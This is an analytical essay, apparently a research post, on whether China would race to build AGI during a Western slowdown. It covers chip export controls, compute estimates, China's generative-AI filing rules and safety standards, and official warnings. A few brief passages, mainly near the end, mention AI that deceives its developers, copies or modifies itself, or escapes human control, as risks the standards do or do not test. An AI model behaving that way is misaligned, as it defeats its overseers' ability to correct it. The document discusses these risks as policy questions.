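People who think China is competing for AGI reply that its government doesn't need to say so, because the companies' aims are public and the state can call on them when it wants to. Graylin thinks commercial rivalry drives most of what the companies do, but he agrees that Beijing can direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake. He notes that it has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Even half a sentence in a five-year plan may matter. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion points out that such plans often influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and expects more concrete policies to follow.

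William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that China is pursuing AGI by a route that American observers tend to overlook. Some state-backed institutes doubt that ever larger language models will be enough to reach AGI, so they work on systems inspired by the brain or on ones that learn by acting in the physical world. Hannas and colleagues describe how institutes and companies in Wuhan are putting AI into industry and public services partly to improve the AI itself.

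If Hannas and colleagues are right, many of the facts that Chan cites support both sides. Thousands of robots in factories would make goods more cheaply and also produce data for more general AI. The five-year plan puts embodied and swarm intelligence in the same sentence as general AI. Anyone who looked only for enormous data centres would miss this kind of race. But the race matters to a Western slowdown only if this route to general AI works. So far the most capable general systems, including the best Chinese ones, have been large models trained with vast amounts of computing power.

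Chan says China's armed forces and security agencies have also long wanted AI for attack and defence, and in 2017 the State Council planned for soldiers and civilians to share technology. But the Chinese military could gain a great deal from AI without needing AGI or even a frontier model. Graylin argues that a force needs models it has tested, certified and fitted into its operations. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model for operations against Iran because certifying newer ones took too long.

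A reader's reply to *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, another LessWrong post, points instead to China's drive to make its own chips and its huge output of AI research. Chan even calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like". The effort shows that Beijing can mobilise on a grand scale when it thinks something is vital, but so far it has done this for chips and not for AGI. The chips could also be used to build AGI, however, so China will be better placed to race later if its leaders change their minds.

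### What would a race look like?

If Beijing were racing to build AGI, it would probably put its best researchers in one national project and give them most of the country's advanced chips. It would also have reason to keep the resulting models secret and stop the people who built them from travelling. A policy centred on applications would not require these measures, though it might include milder versions of some of them.

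No central AGI project was publicly known by October 2026. That month, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A secret project could still exist, but secrecy tends to leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, usually publish detailed papers with each major release, according to Graylin. He also says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025, which would be odd if the company had been part of a state programme.

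The new five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, explains in the DigiChina forum that companies working on state-funded projects are to have more say over their technical methods, partners and spending. Charles Sun, another contributor, thinks Beijing influences these companies through incentives. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 per cent less for power. These measures push companies towards Chinese hardware but let them decide what to train on it. On this evidence, the Chinese state is continuing at its own pace, and the companies that want AGI are competing with one another as well as with the Americans.

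China is pooling its chips, but in a way that suggests a purpose other than racing to AGI. The plan would create a national network to send computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at Trivium China, told DigiChina that the aim is to get more out of existing hardware after local governments rushed to build data centres with little regard for demand. A frontier training run usually needs many thousands of chips working closely together, which scattered, half-empty data centres can't easily provide. It would be a clearer sign of racing if China ordered most of the best chips to go to one or two developers, or went beyond feasibility studies and built the largest clusters for them, but neither has been reported.

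Of the signs that would suggest China is trying to build AGI first, travel restrictions have come closest to appearing. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing evidently thinks they have knowledge worth protecting. It may also have feared that foreign companies would recruit them or that American authorities would detain them. It could have such worries about experts in any important technology.

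Chinese developers still mostly publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, so American laboratories can study and copy whatever is new in them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao model closed, and Graylin reports that Alibaba is debating how much to give away. Their reasons seem to be commercial, since a company that gives away its best model will struggle to charge for it. A developer also loses less by sharing its models while it is behind, because its rivals have less to learn from them. If a Western slowdown let Chinese developers reach the front, they would have more to lose by sharing, and Beijing might be less willing to let them.

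## Could China speed up with the chips it has?

If Beijing decided to race, Chinese developers would need much more computing power for frontier models than they have now. They need chips to train models and more chips for inference, which means answering customers' requests. Chinese companies import some chips, get others from smugglers or Chinese makers, and rent time on chips in foreign data centres. American rules restrict all of these sources, and Beijing itself restricts imports.

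### What Washington and Beijing allow

The American controls mainly target chips from Nvidia, which dominates the world market. After the first two bans, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that it could still sell to China.

| Date | American decision | What it left Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the A100 and anything as powerful | About 240,000 A800s and H800s, which have slower links between chips |
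| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | About 1.5 million H20s, good at inference but weak at training |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need | Stockpiles of foreign memory |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, with some licences later | Mostly Chinese, smuggled and rented chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | A limited number of H200s |
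| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies abroad | Small rentals, unless Washington approves more |

The quantities come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use.

The H200 decision could have greatly increased China's computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) writes that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, and calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Far fewer arrived. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but by November several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Another 600,000 or so were held in Hong Kong because Beijing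 would not let them into the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China without explaining why.

Part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. It refused H20s and went on refusing after Washington offered better chips, so it probably did want to protect Chinese chipmakers. McGuire had thought the earlier refusal was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Letting in all 600,000 H200s would add about a fifth to the computing power China is likely to have at home at the end of 2026, and Beijing could do it quickly if Washington did not step in.

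The November rule covers chips that never enter China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule could hurt frontier training in particular, because Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

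### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, manufactures most of them. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and China cannot buy. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which costs more and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. It also leaves SMIC at roughly the manufacturing generation Nvidia used for the A100 in 2020. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek found Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100.

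Memory has been another bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to feed it data fast enough, and China has made little of its own. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because memory was short. Many of those dies may have come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so Huawei's recent output may overstate how much SMIC can make.

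Output is nevertheless rising. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is about 1.1 million a year, close to McGuire's middle forecast for 2026 and about half his highest. On the middle forecast, Huawei would produce less than 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1 per cent by 2027.

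Huawei would struggle to make more chips quickly. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC wants to make 100,000 wafers a month with its most advanced processes, five times as many as before, and half a million by 2030. A wafer is the disc from which a factory cuts many dies, and making more wafers may not yield many more finished chips unless yields and memory supply improve too.

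A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Huawei had planned to release its Ascend 960 chip at the end of 2027, but Mint's *Huawei's Plan to Become China's Nvidia* reports that the first version will now come out in the first quarter of that year. The Ascend 960 should roughly match Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

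In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". His admission is more believable because it appeared in a state newspaper.

### How much computing power does China have?

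ChinaTalk adds up the four sources in H100-equivalents, which it gets by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Each range is meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Source | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
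| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of the total is inside China. Peak speed overstates how well some chips perform. For example, ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's test suggests 0.6.

The table's figure for smuggled chips may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Using that estimate in the table raises the number of chips inside China to about 2 million. Smuggled chips would again be about a third, so the two counts mostly agree on the chips that weren't smuggled.

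Rented chips are the hardest to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The high end looks unlikely, because a companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's models need for training and customers and got 2.8 million, matching an earlier total that its author had not seen. He admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

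ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and data centres abroad. That delay would matter if a single run used chips in both places, but a company that trains its model entirely in Malaysia only needs fast links inside the Malaysian data centre. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that Chinese companies train this way. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. These patterns suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed to be sold to China, but they could come from either smuggled or rented chips.

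### Why Chinese laboratories are further behind than the totals suggest

ChinaTalk's total would be about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites similar estimates of about 15 per cent for China and 70 per cent for the United States, a gap of nearly five to one. The gap between individual laboratories is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as all the AI chips inside China. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million.

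OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Nobody publishes a similar split for China as a whole. But at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said daily demand took up "the vast majority" of the computing power available. He estimated that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. If he had OpenAI in mind, a Chinese laboratory would have the equivalent of 17,000 to 170,000 H100s, most of them serving customers.

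Speakers at the conference put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, and one of them called even that highly optimistic, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, thought the gap might be growing, since American companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, however, thought the leading company in three to five years could be Chinese. He pointed to electric cars, in which Chinese companies had come from behind, but said China needed better chipmaking and more willingness to take risks in research.

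People who run labs always want more chips, so they may overstate the shortage. They also had no reason to assume that the Americans would slow down, so their 20 per cent is an estimate of the chance that China could overtake rivals working at full speed. It would presumably be higher if those rivals stopped.

### How much would one frontier run take?

China could get more from its existing chips by using many of them together on one model. According to McGuire, the largest AI data centre in late 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. A frontier training run that filled Colossus for three months would have needed about 15 per cent of the AI chips inside China over the same period. Several Chinese companies have recently obtained 10,000 H200s each, and the same run would have taken any one of them nearly seven years on those chips.

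But the computing power that frontier runs require has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, McGuire says. China's stock of chips is growing too. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that these would be a quarter and a third of China's total. That leaves about 3 million and 5.6 million inside China. The table compares those stocks with a three-month frontier run. The rows for 2027 assume that a Western slowdown begins at the end of 2026 and that, at half pace, runs grow by a factor of about 2.05 a year (the square root of 4.2).

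| Date and Western pace | H100s for the run | H100-equivalents inside China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 275,000 | 1.8 million | 15% |
| End of 2026 | 1.2 million | 3.0 million | 39% |
| End of 2027, West at full pace | 4.9 million | 5.6 million | 87% |
| End of 2027, West at half pace | 2.4 million | 5.6 million | 42% |
| End of 2027, West stopped | 1.2 million | 5.6 million | 21% |

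The later rows are rough extrapolations, and China's stock may grow more slowly now that Nvidia has stopped its shipments. But they show how much a slowdown would help China. Matching the largest American run would soon take nearly all of China's stock if American companies keep going, but a fifth of it if they stop.

A race would take more than a single training run, because laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments. Half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would be about 870,000 H100s, or nearly half the chips then in China. To match one American laboratory's research, the Chinese government would have had to take those chips from services that people already used, which would have conflicted with the aim of its own "AI Plus" policy.

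Making the chips work together would also be hard. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), and they contain several kinds of chip that need different software. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network across 40 cities that supposedly reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but the claim comes from a vendor's blog, and nobody is known to have trained a frontier model that way. A simpler plan would be to gather only Ascend 910Cs. If each has 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, the 2025 run would have needed about 460,000 of the roughly 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts.

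Such a cluster would use a lot of power, since Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. China can supply that power more easily than most countries: McGuire accepts that it equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, and Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* mentions its cheap, abundant energy. The state also has plenty of money for chip factories and data centres. Extra power and money don't help much while SMIC is at full capacity, but both would help later if SMIC could make more chips.

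Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of their chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, there is no strong evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently than American ones, and new methods soon spread between the two countries. Such methods would help China catch up only if American companies stopped using them.

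### A one-year slowdown and a five-year one

Chinese developers need about as many new chips as they had planned for to continue at their own pace, and would need more, soon, to speed up. In the first half of 2026 Chinese data centres received about 2 million AI chips of all kinds. That was only slightly more than a year earlier on IDC's figures, because a fall in graphics chips, mostly Nvidia's, offset most of the growth in Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories still released strong models that summer. So the shortage before November prevented a broad acceleration but did not stop them from continuing at their own pace.

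The rental rule may now slow Chinese AI companies down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said his company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. An analyst at Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals. All three may be exaggerating, and smugglers or new middlemen may make up part of the shortage. But if the shortage slowed China, the American lead would last as long as if China had chosen to slow down by the same amount.

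In a one-year Western slowdown, China probably could not speed up its AI work broadly. New factories would take too long to help, and SMIC has almost no spare capacity. Beijing could let in the H200s in Hong Kong and divert chips from ordinary services. Those chips might be enough for one or two very large training runs. If China was already close behind, one successful run might put it ahead for a while, but it would have trouble keeping up the experiments needed for the next model.

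If the West stopped developing AI completely for five years, China would have time to build up enough chips that a shortage would no longer protect the American lead. Even if China got no more chips from abroad and Huawei's output never rose above its 2026 rate, Huawei would add about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in that time, counting each chip as 0.6 of an H100. That is almost three times what the largest run at the end of 2026 would need, though some older chips would have worn out by then.

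China would find it much harder to sustain half pace for five years. The largest runs would still grow about 36-fold, to the equivalent of more than 40 million H100s working for three months. That is twice as many as leading designers have sold so far, and American companies might not manage it either. China would need SMIC to come near its 2030 target with decent yields, and probably EUV machines of its own. Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on private conversations, says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips.

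Washington's own decisions could shorten America's lead. Astral Codex Ten cites Institute for Progress projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

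## Do China's own rules already slow its AI developers?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the model for forbidden content and let officials test it too. These tests have delayed some products by months. The rules have much less effect on how fast companies build new models, because they apply to public services and mostly don't cover research.

### From a form to a test

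The CAC, China's internet regulator, began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video app. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to file a description and a self-assessment in a registry within ten working days after launch. The first thirty filings appeared that August and included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) reported. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar content, followed in January 2023. Providers had to label synthetic content, keep it from harming the "nation's image" and file their algorithms in the same registry.

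The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, repeat the duty to file in nearly the same words, but officials built a much harder procedure around it. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reconstructed that procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company normally starts with the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it must then file the model separately, along with its rules for training-data labelers, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also opens accounts for provincial regulators, who test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

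Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now just register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, as a licensing authority would. The repeated testing supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. No company formally fails, so nobody knows how many models are stuck. The Chinese outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, and about 45 per cent had registered. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to launch them.

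### What the model has to pass

Since November 2025 a national standard has set out how companies should test their models. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasions of privacy and unreliable medical advice. The pass marks below come from the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

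| What the company checks | Minimum size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
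| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from making its model refuse every political question. The model may decline no more than 15 out of 300 questions that it should answer, which cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so it has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept. Filters added afterwards do not help it pass, because the standard applies to the model's own output. But the 90 per cent pass mark is lenient, since a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

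The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and should update it weekly. When regulators send a filing back, they often complain that the list covers too little, especially on politics, according to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions.

The standard is officially only a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft the standard, so leading developers can probably meet its requirements.

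### How long companies wait

In *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 filings, Qian reports that approval takes about two to five months for a new model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one.

The rules probably slowed companies most in 2023. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy regulation for the late start of Chinese chatbots. Officials approved the first eight for public release that August, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot by invitation since March, about five months before its public launch. But China was already behind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before Beijing had drafted rules for generative AI. Export controls on chips had also begun a month earlier. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* found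 that leading developers kept building and launching models while regulators were developing the rules.

Filing has since become routine. There were 190 registered services in August 2024. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) puts the total at 988 by the end of June 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts it at 1,245 on 31 October, an increase of about two services a day. Another 955 applications that run on registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, so they don't show how many models or companies China has. But with so many approvals, the regulator probably isn't trying to keep AI away from the public. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June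 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

Local governments even pay companies to file. Qian found dozens of cities offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. The top reward is more than MiniMax says it spent renting computing power to train its M1 model. Officials cite the number of local filings as evidence of innovation, so some companies may file mainly for the subsidy.

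For the most advanced developers, the wait matters even less. One filing covers a family of models, and developers rarely file again for a new version. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and all of Alibaba's Qwen models share another. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after a major update, but in practice they don't have to wait for the regulator again. The delay of two to five months therefore falls mostly on newcomers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the companies most likely to overtake a West that had slowed down, got through it long ago.

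### Why training continues

The first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, was much stricter than the final version from that July. The table compares translations from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
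|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and public services | Public services only. Research and systems not offered to the mainland public are exempt |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| What the model produces | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
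| Forbidden content | Companies must prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Companies must remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks, because the Chinese sentence in the draft can also mean companies that develop or use such products in order to serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered pure research. The final text clearly excludes pure research. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the change came about after Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that the final version was more tolerant of immature services.

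Because of the exemption, a company needs no approval from the CAC under the Interim Measures to train a model, however large. Training from scratch uses most of the computing power that goes into a new model, and it is finished before regulators see anything. If they object to the model's answers, the company can usually correct them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on chosen examples and takes far less computing power. In the meantime, its researchers can start on the next model, and the company can launch the current one abroad, as Bit Wise suggests some companies may do.

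If the rules delayed the release of every Chinese model by three months, users would always be three months behind, but the models would still improve at the same speed. A fixed delay therefore adds to the American lead L and leaves the Chinese pace c unchanged. Publicly released Chinese models would take longer to catch up, even though the best model inside a Chinese laboratory might already be ahead.

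Content control does hinder training in some ways. The 5 per cent limit could exclude useful websites, especially foreign ones, and staff who clean data or write test questions can't work on new methods. A company waiting for approval also loses revenue and user feedback. Nobody seems to have measured how much this weakens Chinese models, but the effect can't be large, given how close Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came to the best American models in 2026.

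The exemption also covers recursive self-improvement, since a company could pursue it internally without offering the models to the public.

### The newer rules

Beijing has kept adding rules, mostly about how AI affects its users. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in file metadata, under a standard that Tech Jack Solutions lists as mandatory. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. The article provides for closer monitoring of risks and state support for research and computing infrastructure, but sets no limit on training.

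Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Even before then, the rules were leading two of China's largest AI companies to give up a product they already offered, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Only one of the 133 services registered in September and October was of this kind. Regulators can evidently remove a product from the market quickly, but companion chatbots have little to do with frontier AI.

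A general AI law could go further and cover training or internal use. The State Council has been working on one since mid-2023, according to The Wire China. In May 2026 Beijing said it was speeding up the work, but China still had no such law in early December (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

### Would a party that fears free speech fear uncontrolled AI?

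Some people expect the Communist Party to be more cautious about AI than American companies are, because it dislikes anything it can't control. This view has some support, since Chinese officials already test chatbots before the public can use them and can order a company to suspend its service. Bit Wise suggests that the same procedure could one day be used to check frontier models for more serious dangers.

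China's censors worry about what citizens read, but a model can give the approved answer to every political question and still deceive its developers or help someone write malware. The officials who test chatbots also specialise in content. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the tests focus on content, though the CAC doesn't publish what it looks for.

A company can pass every test in the 2025 national standard without checking whether its model might escape control. The standard's February 2024 predecessor told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks (CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing that passage, and none of its 31 risks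 is about losing control of an AI system. The drafters may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere, for instance in the CAC's safety framework, which is not binding.

The Party does not always put control first, even over speech. It softened the draft rules within three months because it wanted Chinese companies to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment also warns against treating the rules as orders from the top, because they come out of a long exchange among officials and people outside government. Top leaders' general fear of disorder would have to shape the rules through that process before it limited any company's training runs.

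Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress in general. If his view is common among advisers, fear of uncontrolled AI might lead Beijing to ban certain kinds of systems while continuing to develop more advanced AI.

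### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Beijing has shown that it can stop profitable companies. In late 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company linked to Alibaba, at the last minute. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after Didi listed in New York. It also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring business, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. State bodies took seats on the boards of some technology companies. Officials used competition law, cybersecurity reviews and political pressure, so Beijing would not need an AI law to stop an AI company.

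Singer and Sheehan attribute the campaign to the confidence of China's leaders at the time. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, so it seemed the country could impose strict rules without much harm.

By 2023 that confidence had gone. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. People had protested against the Covid lockdowns, a property crisis was deepening, and ChatGPT and the American chip controls had come as shocks. The government relaxed its control and gave the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, a larger role in AI policy. In April 2025 China passed a law promising private companies stronger protection, which Ó hÉigeartaigh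 and Loke took as a sign that the state was loosening its control.

Worries about growth clearly helped to end the campaign, but they arose alongside the fear of falling behind in AI, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The difference matters because Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear falling behind if American laboratories held back, and on Singer and Sheehan's account confident leaders tend to tighten control. A weak economy would still push them to let AI companies grow. Singer and Sheehan thought in 2025 that these two pressures had begun to favor opposite policies for the first time since 2017, which made Beijing's next move harder to predict. The pattern they describe also rests on only a few policy changes in eight years.

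The campaign is weaker evidence that Beijing would stop frontier AI. It mostly targeted consumer businesses with a great deal of money, data or influence, which foreign rivals could not easily replace because China shielded its home market. Halting AI research while American companies carried on would do China much more harm, though a Western slowdown would reduce that harm. Beijing could then hold its own companies back for a year or two, as it did from 2020 to 2022, but it would have to sustain a five-year slowdown through any economic downturn that made growth urgent again.

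## Do Chinese warnings about AI danger commit the government to anything?

In 2026 Chinese officials, Party journals and state-employed scientists repeatedly warned that AI could threaten political order or escape human control. If the government takes these warnings seriously, it may be willing to slow its own developers, at least while the West holds back. But such warnings are also an easy way for China to look responsible abroad.

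### How to read a warning

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it proves false. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, lists four points Xi Jinping made about AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One was to keep AI safe and controllable. That point set no limit that a company or ministry could break, so nobody could later show that Xi had gone back on his word.

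A costly signal is an act that a government would avoid if it did not mean what it said. China's rules on human-like AI are an example, because they led ByteDance and Alibaba to stop offering custom companions. Beijing evidently cares about how chatbots affect their users, but the rules don't show whether it fears losing control of AI.

To tell whether a statement commits the government to anything, it helps to ask who is speaking, to which audience, whether the text binds anyone, and whether money or enforcement follows. The table covers the first three questions for the usual sources.

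| Speaker | Main audience | Whom the text binds |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee, in a formal decision | Party and state officials | Officials, who have to turn it into policy |
| Xi Jinping, in a speech | Officials, or foreign governments | Nobody directly, but officials study and quote it |
| CAC and other ministries, in regulations | Companies | Companies, with penalties |
| Standards bodies, in a guidance framework | Companies and specialists | Nobody |
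| Party journals | Party members and officials | Nobody |
| Scientists and advisers | The public, officials and foreign colleagues | Nobody |

The clearest call for restraint in China's state press came from a scientist. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue on superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng doubted that the usual way of training models to follow human values would work on a superintelligence. He said it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush society into a disaster it could not undo.

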